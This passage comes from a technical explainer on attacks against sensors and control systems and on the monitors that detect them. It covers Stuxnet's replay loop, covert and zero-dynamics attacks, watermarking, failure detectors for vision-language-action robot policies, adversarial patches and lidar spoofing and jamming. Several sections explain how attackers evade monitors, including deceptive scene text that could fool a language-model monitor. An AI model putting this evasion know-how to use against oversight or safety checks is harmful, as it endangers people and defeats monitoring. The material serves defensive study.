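In simulation, the deviation exceeded 100 m on a 5 km mission. Dash and colleagues describe its growth as almost linear and expect much larger effects on longer flights. However, they also report a deviation of 30 m on a 100 m mission. Linear growth would turn that into 1,500 m over 5 km, so the actual growth appears to be slower. These figures are therefore a poor basis for estimating the deviation on a 20 km delivery.

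Landing was a weak point. When the real drone switched from flying to landing, the model's prediction of its roll angle was off by up to 11 degrees without any attack, so a monitor with one fixed limit has to tolerate at least that much error throughout the flight. Attacks timed for this switch made the drone ignore a landing command and keep climbing in one test, and made it crash in simulation. Dash and colleagues suggest a separate limit for each phase of flight, which would allow a tighter limit in steady flight. Landing would still need a loose one until someone improves the model.

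Some larger attacks failed because the drone overshot its path and triggered a separate fail-safe that forced it to land. Dash and colleagues note that an attacker might want a forced landing if it happens in a convenient place.

### Replayed readings and Stuxnet

In a replay attack, the attacker records sensor readings during normal operation and plays them back while doing something else to the machine. The attacker needs control of the data link or the controller, but doesn't need a model to produce believable readings, because the recording already has the right values and amount of noise.

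Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, replayed sensor readings. Langner (2013) analysed its code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* and found two separate attacks, of which only the older one did this. The older attack took over the controllers of the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. Each controller handled the valves and pressure sensors for up to 984 centrifuges.

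The software recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values. During the attack, it replayed them in a loop to the controller's own program, and therefore to the control-room screens and any software alarms that used the same data. The controller's program kept running, but its commands no longer had any effect. Meanwhile, the attack closed valves, which raised the pressure in the centrifuges.

The plant also had separate pressure controllers that could have released the excess gas, and replaying values in the main controller would not have affected them. Langner believes the attackers changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers treated any pressure as normal, though he says some uncertainty remains. If he is right, the attackers had to defeat this independent backup separately.

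The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuges' rotors and did not replay anything. It suspended the normal control program for up to an hour, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating. Because rotor speed is normally constant, a frozen value looked right. Langner points out that most accounts of Stuxnet wrongly attribute the recording to this attack. He also thinks staff could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

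The extent of Stuxnet's damage is uncertain. The nuclear analysts Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) report in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than usual breakage would explain. They consider Stuxnet a possible cause. Langner cautions that no outsider knows how many controllers it infected, and that the plant's problems could have had another cause.

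Real noise never repeats exactly, so a monitor that compared each reading with those from the past few minutes would have detected the 21-second loop. The monitor would have had to receive the readings by another route, though, because the malware controlled everything that passed through the infected controller. A longer recording would also have made the repetition harder to find.

### Attacks through the commands

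A replay looks wrong as soon as the controller does something new. If the controller orders the shuttle to brake and the replayed wheel speed stays constant, the residual jumps. A covert attack, which the control engineer Roy Smith described in 2011, avoids this by altering both the commands and the readings. The attacker adds a false command, calculates its effect with a model of the machine, and subtracts that effect from the readings. If the false command speeds the shuttle up by 2 m/s, the attacker takes 2 m/s off the reported speed, so the readings still show a normal response to the controller's commands.

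This is the most powerful of these attacks and the most demanding. The attacker needs access in both directions and a very accurate model, because any error in the model appears in the residual. Urbina and colleagues found that even a simpler hidden attack on commands was harder than one on sensors, because the attacker cannot perfectly predict the reading a false command will produce. The subtraction also fails if even one sensor that responds to the false command is out of the attacker's reach.

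A zero-dynamics attack alters only the commands and leaves every sensor reading genuine. It works when changes inside the system can cancel out at the sensors. Suppose a plant measures only the combined weight of two water tanks. An attacker who controls the pumps can fill one tank exactly as fast as the other empties, so the measured weight stays constant until the first tank overflows. In most real systems the right commands are less obvious, and the attacker has to calculate them from the equations that describe the process.

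*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) notes that classical fault-detection filters miss these attacks, because the readings are the same as if nothing had happened. The remedy is to change what the sensors measure, for example by adding a level gauge to one of the tanks.

Showkatbakhsh and colleagues also give an exact condition for recovering the state when an attacker controls up to $r$ commands and $s$ sensors. After any $2s$ sensors are removed, the remaining readings must still determine the state even if any $2r$ commands are unknown. Recovery is possible only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors, as in the earlier results, but there is no such general limit for commands. If enough correct sensors measure the shuttle's position and speed directly, they reveal its movements no matter what the motors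 were told to do. Like the earlier results, this one assumes a linear model without noise.

### Watermarking the commands

A controller can test whether its readings are live by adding a small, secret random variation to each command and checking the readings for its effect. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed this defence against replay attacks, now called physical watermarking, in 2009. A recording contains the response to old variations, so it doesn't match the new ones.

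Suppose the shuttle varies its speed command ten times a second by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, and the noise in its measured speed is 0.2 m/s. For each reading, the monitor multiplies the secret variation by the difference between the measured speed and the original command. If the readings are live, these products average about $0.1^2 = 0.01$. If they are a recording, the average is about zero. After 100 readings, or ten seconds, the two cases are about four standard deviations apart. (This assumes that the shuttle responds to each variation immediately, which a heavy vehicle would not.)

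The variations make the machine run less smoothly. For a standard linear controller that minimises a combined penalty $J$ for errors and control effort, Mo and Sinopoli showed that the penalty rises by

$$\Delta J = \operatorname{tr}\!\left[(U + B^{T}SB)\,Q\right].$$

Here $Q$ is the covariance of the watermark (its variance, for a single command), $U$ is the penalty on control effort, $B$ describes how commands affect the state, and $S$ is the long-run cost of being in the wrong state. Doubling the size of the variations therefore quadruples the extra cost.

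On the shuttle, two successive variations typically differ by 0.14 m/s. Over a tenth of a second, that is an acceleration of 1.4 m/s², which standing passengers would notice. Halving the variations would halve the acceleration but roughly triple the time needed to detect a recording. An operator could also use the watermark only some of the time, but an attack might then happen while it is off.

Watermarking fails against an attacker who can see the commands and calculate the machine's response to them. That attacker can add the expected response, including the watermark, to the false readings, as a covert attack already does. Watermarking also doesn't detect the slow drift on the shuttle or the false data in the power grid, because in both cases the attacker adds an error to genuine readings, which still contain the watermark.

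Watermarking might have exposed Stuxnet's 21-second loop if the plant had checked for the watermark on equipment that the malware couldn't alter. But the commands passed through the infected controller, so a more elaborate version of the malware could have read the watermark's variations and tried to imitate their effect.

A sensor's noise has a natural pattern that can identify it without extra commands. An experiment listed by CPS-VO, an online research archive, used these patterns to identify individual sensors in two water test beds with more than 90% accuracy. The method also detected attacks designed to avoid triggering statistical monitors. It is useful against an attacker who invents readings, but less so against one who replays recorded readings, because those contain the sensor's own noise.

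### Changing the configuration

The attack on the power grid works only if the attacker knows $H$. The operator can defend against it by secretly changing $H$ from time to time, which researchers call a moving-target defence. Grid operators can do this by adjusting the electrical properties of certain lines, which changes how power divides between them.

For the two shuttles, an equivalent would be a gap sensor that secretly starts to report twice the real distance. An attacker who adds 3 m to shuttle A's position now has to take 6 m off the gap to stay hidden. If the attacker still takes off only 3 m, the readings conflict and the best-fitting estimate leaves a residual of 1 m. But an attacker who adds 3 m to both positions is still undetected, because the gap doesn't change on either scale. A change in configuration exposes only the attacks that depend on the part that changed, so operators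 have to choose changes with particular attacks in mind.

Unlike watermarking, this defence can detect false data added to genuine readings, and the machine doesn't have to shake all the time. However, the new configuration may be less efficient, and the monitor has to switch models at the same moment as the machine changes, or the change itself will cause a false alarm. Many machines also can't change much. A drone can't alter its weight in flight, although it may be able to switch between sensors or control settings.

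The secret also becomes less useful over time, because an attacker who can observe the commands and readings can work out the new model, as Dash and colleagues did for their vehicles with data from five to seven missions. If a drone changed its configuration once a month, the attacker would have plenty of time to do this. Changing it on every flight would make the attacker's task harder, but the operator would then need an accurate model and properly tested alarm limits for every configuration the drone might use.

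## How are learned perception systems and robot policies monitored?

The monitors described so far compare a reading with a prediction, such as the shuttle's speed multiplied by the elapsed time. No calculation that simple can predict a camera image, because the image contains millions of numbers that depend on what every pedestrian, shadow and reflection has done since the last one. There is also no simple way to predict what a neural network will infer from the image, so if the network reports a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the monitor has no expected distance to compare with that figure.

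Engineers can train a second network to predict the next image and treat the difference between the predicted and actual images as a residual. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as computationally demanding and noisy for images.

Many networks also output a confidence score, which looks like a ready-made alarm. A network that classifies objects typically calculates a raw score $s_i$ for every answer it knows, then converts the scores into percentages:

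$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose a network can label objects only as cars, pedestrians or cyclists, and the shuttle encounters an overturned lorry. If the raw scores are 8, 3 and 1, the network reports a car with 99% confidence. Scores of −2, −7 and −9 would also give 99%, although all three are much lower. The percentages compare the three labels with each other and don't show whether any of them fits the object.

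*SAFE* (2025) tested whether a model's confidence can be used to detect failures in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The test measured how often a failed attempt received a higher alarm score than a successful one, so guessing would score 50%. For the model OpenVLA, on tasks the detectors had not seen, four measures of confidence scored between 50% and 54%, while detectors that used the model's internal values scored 72% and 73%. Confidence worked better on another model, π0-FAST, where the best measure reached 69%, but detectors that used internal values still scored higher.

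### What a monitor can check instead

Most monitors for learned systems use one of the following methods, or a combination.

| Monitor | Input | Output | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar-input detector | The image, or the network's internal values for it | Distance from the training data | Flags harmless novelty, and misses familiar scenes that the network handles badly |
| Consistency check | Successive outputs, or outputs from separate networks | Size of the disagreement | Misses an error that stays the same |
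| Failure predictor | Internal values, after training on labelled successes and failures | Estimated risk that the task will fail | Becomes unreliable in conditions missing from its examples |

Seligmann and colleagues' detector of unfamiliar input compares the list of internal values $f$ that the network calculates just before its output with the average $\mu$ of those values over the training data. It uses the chi-squared statistic from the section on runtime monitors, with $f-\mu$ in place of the residuals. Unlike a Kalman filter's prediction of what should be true now, $\mu$ only describes what is usual, so the detector would not flag a camera frozen on an ordinary street scene.

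One consistency check compares a robot policy's successive plans. Many policies plan a short series of movements, have the robot carry out the first few, and then plan again. The new plan should roughly match the unused part of the old one. The check divides any mismatch by the robot's speed, because a one-centimetre difference matters more in slow, precise work.

A robot sometimes has a good reason to change its plan, so the check also smooths the result heavily. Each new mismatch counts for 10% of the score and the previous score for 90%. If the plans suddenly start conflicting and keep doing so, the score takes seven new plans to rise halfway to its final level. It may not rise at all if the robot has frozen or is moving steadily towards the wrong cup.

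### Failure detectors for robots

*Sentinel*, a monitor described in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), addresses this gap by running two checks in parallel. One, called STAC, looks for erratic plans. The other uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to judge whether the robot is making progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that generative policies can produce very different movements from one moment to the next, so a change of plan doesn't prove that anything is wrong. STAC therefore generates a batch of possible plans each time and compares the batches.

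That takes a lot of computing. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured 1.45 seconds per step for batches of 256 plans. The shuttle would travel almost 22 m in that time. In nearly all of their simulated tests, STAC raised the alarm only after a successful robot would have finished the task.

Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful attempts, because robots can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all. Its most reliable version uses a network that converts observations from successful attempts into numbers that follow a bell curve. An unfamiliar observation ends up far from the centre, and that distance is the alarm score. This takes 0.033 to 0.04 seconds per step.

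FAIL-Detect's accuracy is modest. Its best results averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, where accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. A detector at 74% might miss a quarter of the failures and also interrupt a quarter of the successful attempts. These averages somewhat overstate the accuracy an operator could expect, because they use the best of several scoring methods, and an operator would have to choose one in advance.

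*SAFE*, by contrast, learns from failures as well as successes. It found that a failing policy's internal values tended to fall in the same region whatever the task, so a detector trained on some tasks might work on others. The detector is a small network that converts these values into a risk score and adds less than a millisecond per step. In simulation, it averaged 77% to 78% on unseen tasks, by the same measure as before, against 74% for the best alternative. *SAFE* also tested it on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, each with 30 successes and 30 failures.

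The detector often raised the alarm early in an attempt, possibly before the failure. It was trained on labels for whole attempts, so it learned to give a high score to every moment of a failed attempt, including a normal start. An early alarm may therefore partly mean that the robot has begun a task it often fails. *FailureSpot* (2026) addresses this with human labels that mark when each robot first clearly went wrong and when it recovered, if it did.

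Seligmann and colleagues' system can be trained without examples of failures. It raises an alarm if either the unfamiliar-input detector or the consistency check exceeds its limit. They tested it with two policies on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts per policy. Combining the checks was usually a safe choice but not always the best one. When a policy called π0.5 stacked blocks, the consistency check alone scored 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that summarises precision and recall at every possible limit. The unfamiliar-input detector scored 0.73 and the combination 0.81. The same policy's failures were harder to detect on a task with cups, where the combination scored only 0.63.

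Knowing the type of failure would also help, since a robot that has dropped a cup needs a different response from one that is stuck. The detector in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) correctly identified the type of failure on real robots 54% to 57% of the time for tasks it had trained on, compared with 20% for guessing. On new tasks its accuracy fell to between 13% and 22%, no better than guessing.

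### Language models as monitors

A driverless shuttle can misinterpret a scene even when its camera works and its network recognises every object correctly. If a lorry is carrying a set of traffic lights, for example, the shuttle could stop for a red light that controls nothing. A language model may be able to work out that these lights don't apply.

*SAFE* and Seligmann et al. both rule out large vision-language models for fast detection because these models run too slowly. If a model took two seconds to respond, the shuttle would travel 30 m in that time, though the same delay might not matter for a robot folding a towel.

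In 2024, Rohan Sinha and colleagues proposed combining a fast check with a slower language model. The fast check converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with those for normal scenes. The system uses the language model to work out what to do only when the scene looks unusual, and the controller keeps a safe fallback available while it waits. This makes the language model's delay matter less, but the model won't run if the fast check misses an unusual scene.

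If a language model monitors a robot policy through the same camera the policy uses, one image can mislead both. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists attacks that place deceptive signs or text in a robot's surroundings, and these might also mislead a monitor that reads text.

### Setting the limit with conformal prediction

A neural network's score has no natural scale, and its values during normal operation rarely follow a bell curve. Most of these detectors set their threshold by conformal prediction, which needs only a set of normal examples.

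Suppose an engineer records 19 successful attempts by a robot arm and notes the highest alarm score in each. Sorted from lowest to highest, the last four are 0.48, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.71. To flag at most 10% of successful attempts ($\alpha = 0.1$), the engineer uses the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18,$$

which is 0.62. If the next successful attempt takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions in the new ranking. It exceeds 0.62 only if it lands in one of the top two, and the probability of that is 2 in 20, or 10%. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter. A limit of 1% would need at least 99 successful attempts.

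The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 attempts that the engineer might have recorded. If the recorded scores happen to be unusually high, the limit is too high, and if they are unusually low, the robot has more false alarms. There is about an 8% chance that the actual false-alarm rate is above 20%. Recording more attempts reduces this risk.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A detector that always outputs zero would satisfy it, because it would never raise an alarm. The guarantee does not mean that an alarm is 90% likely to be right, because that likelihood also depends on how often the robot fails.

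*SAFE* and Xu and colleagues use a limit that changes during the attempt. At each moment, it is the average score of successful attempts at that point plus a margin, so a normal rise in the score when the gripper closes doesn't set off the alarm. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant limit because some of their tasks varied greatly in length. The calculation is quick. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, three versions took 0.1 to 1.3 milliseconds.

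### When the guarantee lapses

The reasoning depends on the new attempt being interchangeable with the recorded ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. This condition fails if the lighting, objects or instructions change in a way that affects the scores.

Xu and colleagues saw this happen on real robots. In one test the robot had to fold a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, and in another it had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. With limits based on ordinary attempts, most detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly all the successful attempts. Xu and colleagues point out that these successes were often slow or jerky, so perhaps some deserved a warning. Setting new limits from successes in the changed scene helped, but an operator can do that only after noticing the change and collecting enough successes. In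 simulation, the original limits still worked after the camera moved up 10 cm.

Detectors can also be prepared for changes in advance. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added cluttered scenes and reworded instructions to the data used to train a failure detector and set its threshold. On real attempts with a policy called π0, this raised the F1 score to 0.54, from 0.41 for the original *SAFE* method. But labeling every attempt a failure would have scored 0.73, because about 58% of the attempts failed. With π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for labeling every attempt a failure.

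Those scores are averages over nine settings of $\alpha$, from 10% to 90%, so they include limits that no operator would choose. They still show that a conformal limit guarantees little about how useful its detector is.

An attacker deliberately breaks exchangeability. Changing the scene can push successful attempts above the limit and raise the false alarm rate far above the promised 10%. The attacker can also try to keep a failing attempt below the limit, and the guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. Adding known attacks to the recorded attempts doesn't restore the guarantee, because the attacker can switch to a different attack.

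### Attacks on vision-language-action models

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI-controlled robots and similar systems, explains why a false image can do more damage to a robot than to a program that labels photographs. The false image causes a wrong movement, which changes what the camera sees, and the next image leads to a further error.

*Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) found that ordinary disturbances such as blur, noise and changes in brightness raised failure rates, as did printed text and patterned patches.

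Some models resist patches better than others. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested attacks mainly in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Under one patch optimised to mislead the model, OpenVLA succeeded in 0% to 7% of attempts, depending on the group of tasks, and π0 succeeded in 8% to 40%. The researchers optimised their patches on only one of the four groups, so an attacker may not need to know which task the robot will do. Their other attack added a second robot arm to the scene, and success rates were 1% to 7% for OpenVLA and 25% to 61% for π0.

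The defence in the same work compares the camera image with readings from the robot's joint sensors. This restores some of the prediction that learned systems lack, because the joint angles determine where the robot's arm should be. But the joint sensors don't measure the cup's position, so a false image of the cup may still go unnoticed.

These success rates come from simulation. A real patch has to work from changing distances and angles, in changing light, and while the robot's arm may cover part of it. A patch also changes only what the camera sees, and attacks on the sensor itself have had less attention. Both *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* single out the 2025 work *Phantom Menace* for interfering directly with the sensors of vision-language-action models.

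A failure detector may not catch such attacks. A detector that uses the policy's internal values depends on the same camera and network as the policy, so one patch can affect both the policy and the detector. The tests of FAIL-Detect and *SAFE* covered accidents, disturbances and new tasks, but not an attacker trying to fool the detector. Dash and colleagues' drone tests showed that a monitor's results can change substantially when an attacker tries to fool it.

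### Blocked sensors and misunderstood scenes

Even without an attacker, driverless cars sometimes fail because their sensors don't detect enough of the road, or because their software misinterprets what the sensors detect or chooses the wrong action.

Tesla's driver-assistance system includes software that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras' view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports on nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, a newer version might have made a difference in three of the nine.

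In March 2026, the agency upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). It had not yet established a defect. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). These delays matter as much as the detection rate, because a correct warning half a second before a crash does little good. NHTSA also requested the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

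Smoke is harder to classify because it blocks the view and is itself something the software should recognise. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed with guidance from a remote operator. Zoox recalled the software on 105 vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), and released an update on July 15. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar events.

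On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be impassable, and drove on at reduced speed. A better sensor monitor would not have helped, because the car detected the water but responded wrongly. Waymo's recall over flooded roads covers 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

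A later Waymo recall concerned cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. The company's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as wrongly prioritising other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both. A monitor that flags unfamiliar scenes might help with the failure to recognise the zone, but catching wrong priorities requires a check on the car's decisions.

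In 2025, Zoox recalled software that could lose track of a person lying right beside a stopped car and then let the car drive off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) mentions a different kind of independent check, a system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. It can work even when the tracking software has lost the person, but only after the car has hit someone.

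## How well can a single sensor tell a real signal from a forged one?

The monitors described so far check a reading after the sensor has produced it, but a sensor can also test the incoming signal before producing a reading. The tests in today's sensors are mainly meant to stop neighbouring devices from interfering with each other, and a deliberate attacker can get past many of them.

Lidar is the clearest example. It sends out a laser pulse, measures the time $t$ until an echo returns, and calculates the distance

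$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, point out that an ordinary lidar cannot distinguish an echo from any other light that arrives while it is waiting for one. A pulse that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the lidar fires gives a distance of 30 m, whether it bounced off a wall or came from an attacker's laser. By the time encryption applies, the number is already false.

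A sensor can reject a forged signal only if the real one contains something an attacker can't predict or copy. A lidar can add this itself because it emits the light it measures. A GNSS receiver doesn't transmit the signal it measures, so the satellites would have to add it. An inertial sensor measures its own movement, which can't carry such a signature.

Even a perfect check for forgery would show only that a signal is genuine, and a genuine signal can still mislead the system. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes a specially shaped object that, when placed on a vehicle's roof, hid the whole vehicle from lidar-based detection 80% of the time. The attack used no laser other than the lidar's own, so the reflections it received were genuine.

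### Fake objects

Research on forged lidar signals long concentrated on one model, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa et al., 2023) extended this work to nine lidars released between 2016 and 2021. On the VLP-16, its attack could place more than 6,000 false points in a chosen shape, such as a car or a person. Earlier attacks of this type placed about 200. A real car just ahead produces about 2,000 points, so an attacker could now fake a convincing car without exploiting a weakness in the detection software.

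The attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire, because the delay between the lidar's pulse and the false one determines the false distance. Many newer lidars vary their timing at random to avoid interference from other lidars. If the attacker's prediction is wrong by 100 nanoseconds, the false point ends up 15 m from where the attacker intended. In the five lidars with this feature, the variation was large enough to cause errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 m to 110 m.

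The main comparison covered seven of the nine lidars, and the team could draw a chosen shape with false points on only one of them, the VLP-16. The other older model fires two lasers at once, so its false points always appeared in pairs at the same distance. Random timing protected four of the five newer lidars, and the fifth used pulse fingerprinting instead.

A scattered cloud of false points can still look like a car to some software. Sato and colleagues simulated this with a single neural-network design trained on five data sets. With random timing, the fake car fooled the version trained on data from Apollo (Baidu's driving software) in 10% of cases on average and the Waymo version in 16%. It fooled the version trained on Lyft's data in 90% of cases and the one trained on nuScenes, another public data set, every time. The last two could recognise a car from as few as ten points. That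 probably helps with distant cars, but it also makes the software easy to fool.

### Missing objects

An attacker can hide a real object from a lidar without precise timing by flooding the sensor with pulses, so that false light masks the real echo in almost every measurement. The points that would have shown a pedestrian then appear at random distances or disappear. This is closer to jamming than to spoofing, because the lidar has no usable reading in those directions.

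Randomizing the timing of a lidar's pulses didn't prevent the attack. The flood of laser pulses removed 80% of the points in the affected area on one lidar with this feature and 91% on another. A third lost only 28 points because it used an unusual wavelength for which the team had no suitable laser. In an outdoor test, the attack made Apollo's detection software miss five real cars for more than ten seconds.

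The lidar with pulse fingerprinting did much better and lost only 2.1% of its points. It appears to send pulses in pairs, with an interval that keeps changing, and to accept an echo only if its interval matches. (The manufacturer hasn't published the details, so Sato and colleagues inferred this from measurements.)

In simulations, fingerprinting reduced the success of attacks that hide real objects by 63% on average compared with the VLP-16 lidar, but reduced the success of attacks that add fake objects by only 3%. About 100 false points still got through, which is enough to suggest a nonexistent car but far too few to hide a real one.

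### A moving car

In those experiments, the attacker was no more than 10 m from a lidar that wasn't on a moving car. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025) repeated the attack on a private road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian, who stood 2 m to the side of the lane for safety. The attack equipment was 10 m beyond the pedestrian and started targeting the lidar from about 110 m away. The road was straight and flat, and the team knew the lidar's height in advance.

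The first lidar had random timing but no fingerprinting. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away. The team chose 20 m because that is roughly the braking distance at this speed, excluding reaction time. If the pedestrian were in the lane and reappeared at 20 m, a car that took half a second to start braking would still be travelling at almost 40 km/h when it reached them.

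The team also developed an attack on fingerprinted lidars. It floods the lidar with pulses so densely that some pair will have roughly the right interval by chance. The attacker has to know roughly when the lidar is scanning the target. In a stationary indoor test, the attack removed 96% of the points from one fingerprinted lidar and 100% from another. A third was vulnerable even to the original flood.

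The road test of this second attack is harder to interpret. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, with and without the attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Missed without attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50–70 m | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 51% | 50% |

Beyond 40 m the attack was completely effective. At 20–30 m, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the test doesn't show that the attack had any effect there. The 96% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to fingerprinted lidars. Sato and colleagues explain that their equipment sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light, and they expect a better receiver would help.

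They also tested a self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h during an attack. In another test, it stopped from 15 km/h for a wall that didn't exist. The vehicle had an older lidar without random timing and detected objects using only lidar data. The tests show that false points can cause a collision, but not that they would do so in a commercial robotaxi, which may have unpublished defences.

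### Detecting the flood and recovering the scene

Sato and colleagues think the vehicle should be able to tell fairly easily that something is wrong, because a flood produces a distinctive pattern of random points. Recovering the pedestrian is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that the jammed points are almost pure noise, with no structure from which to rebuild the scene. It proposes using the full waveform instead, the record of the received light before the lidar reduces it to distances.

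False lidar points can also give a machine the wrong position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in cities and indoor spaces, where lidar has many distinctive features to match and earlier attacks often failed. The shuttle's lidar matching is therefore not a guaranteed check on GNSS. The same team detected the attack by comparing the lidar position with inertial dead reckoning.

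### Checking strength as well as timing

A longer fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but each extra pulse either adds laser light, which could harm people's eyes, or leaves less power for measuring distance. Nonaka and colleagues, at Keio University in Japan, keep the two pulses and randomise their relative strength as well as the interval between them.

For measurement $k$, their lidar chooses an interval $\Delta t_k$ and a strength ratio $r_k$. It accepts a pair of incoming pulses only if the measured interval $\Delta\hat{t}$ and ratio $\hat{r}$ satisfy

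$$|\Delta\hat{t} - \Delta t_k| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat{r} - r_k| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are the tolerances. Suppose the lidar sends pulses 300 nanoseconds apart with strengths of 5 to 3, a ratio of about 1.67, and the tolerances are 15 nanoseconds and 0.2. Two pulses from a flood arrive 290 nanoseconds apart and pass the timing test. But they are equally strong, so their ratio is 1 and the lidar rejects them.

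The rule uses a ratio because the strength of a single echo depends on what the pulse hits. A dark coat reflects much less light than a white wall. Both pulses take the same path to the same coat, so they weaken by the same factor and their ratio stays at 5 to 3. This works only while the receiver responds in proportion to the light. A pulse strong enough to saturate the receiver would distort the ratio.

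The team tested the idea indoors with a pedestrian 40 m away. Without an attack, every measurement succeeded. Under the original flood attack, no measurements succeeded without the check, and 73% succeeded with it. That may well be enough to detect a pedestrian, because in the road tests an attack seemed to have to remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to fool the software completely. The result would be much worse if the lost 27% were all on the pedestrian.

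Nonaka and colleagues recorded two scans at different laser strengths and applied this check to the data afterwards. They haven't shown that the chip itself can send such a pair, measure it and decide in time. They also tested the check only against the original flood. An attacker who knew about the check could vary the strength of the false pulses to try to match the ratio, and the experiment doesn't show how often that would work.

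A relay attack would pass both tests, because it records the lidar's own pulses and sends them back with the right interval and ratio. But the copy can't arrive before the light has travelled to the attacker's device and back. A device 50 m ahead of the shuttle could therefore create a false object 60 m away, but not one 20 m away.

### Switching off the transmitter

A sensor that transmits can also check for a forged signal by briefly switching off its transmitter at random moments while its receiver keeps measuring. No echo should come back during that time, so if the receiver still picks one up, it must come from another source. Yasser Shoukry and colleagues proposed this method in 2015 under the name PyCRA, short for physical challenge-response authentication.

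The method requires nothing from the object being measured, and an attacker can't predict the pauses because they are random. Shoukry and colleagues demonstrated it on magnetic sensors of the type used to measure wheel speed, and on RFID tags, the small radio tags used in access cards.

In 2016, Hocheol Shin and colleagues objected that an attacker can get past PyCRA's test by watching the sensor's transmissions and stopping the false signal as soon as the sensor pauses. Suppose the receiver takes a reading every 10 microseconds. If the attacker can react within 2 microseconds, the false signal will often be gone before the receiver takes its first reading of the pause. The sensor can measure more often, but an attacker who reacts faster can still avoid detection. Shin and colleagues applied the test to a medical device that counts drops of fluid, and their attack got past the test.

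PyCRA relies on the attacker's equipment taking some time to react, but the objection shows that this delay can be too short for the sensor to detect. The test is still useful against a slow or careless attacker, and it should catch a flood that continues regardless of what the lidar does.

But the sensor misses a measurement during each pause, and on a busy road another vehicle's lidar could cause a false alarm in that time. Like other methods that only detect an attack, PyCRA also doesn't recover the real distance.

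### Interference with satellite navigation

A GNSS receiver can't use these methods because it transmits nothing. The signals it receives are very weak, and the format of the civilian ones is public, so a transmitter on the ground can imitate and overpower them. Aviation provides the best evidence of how often this happens. The European Commission (2025) said in July that a growing number of users, including those in civil aviation, were experiencing daily position errors of hundreds of kilometres, often without realising it.

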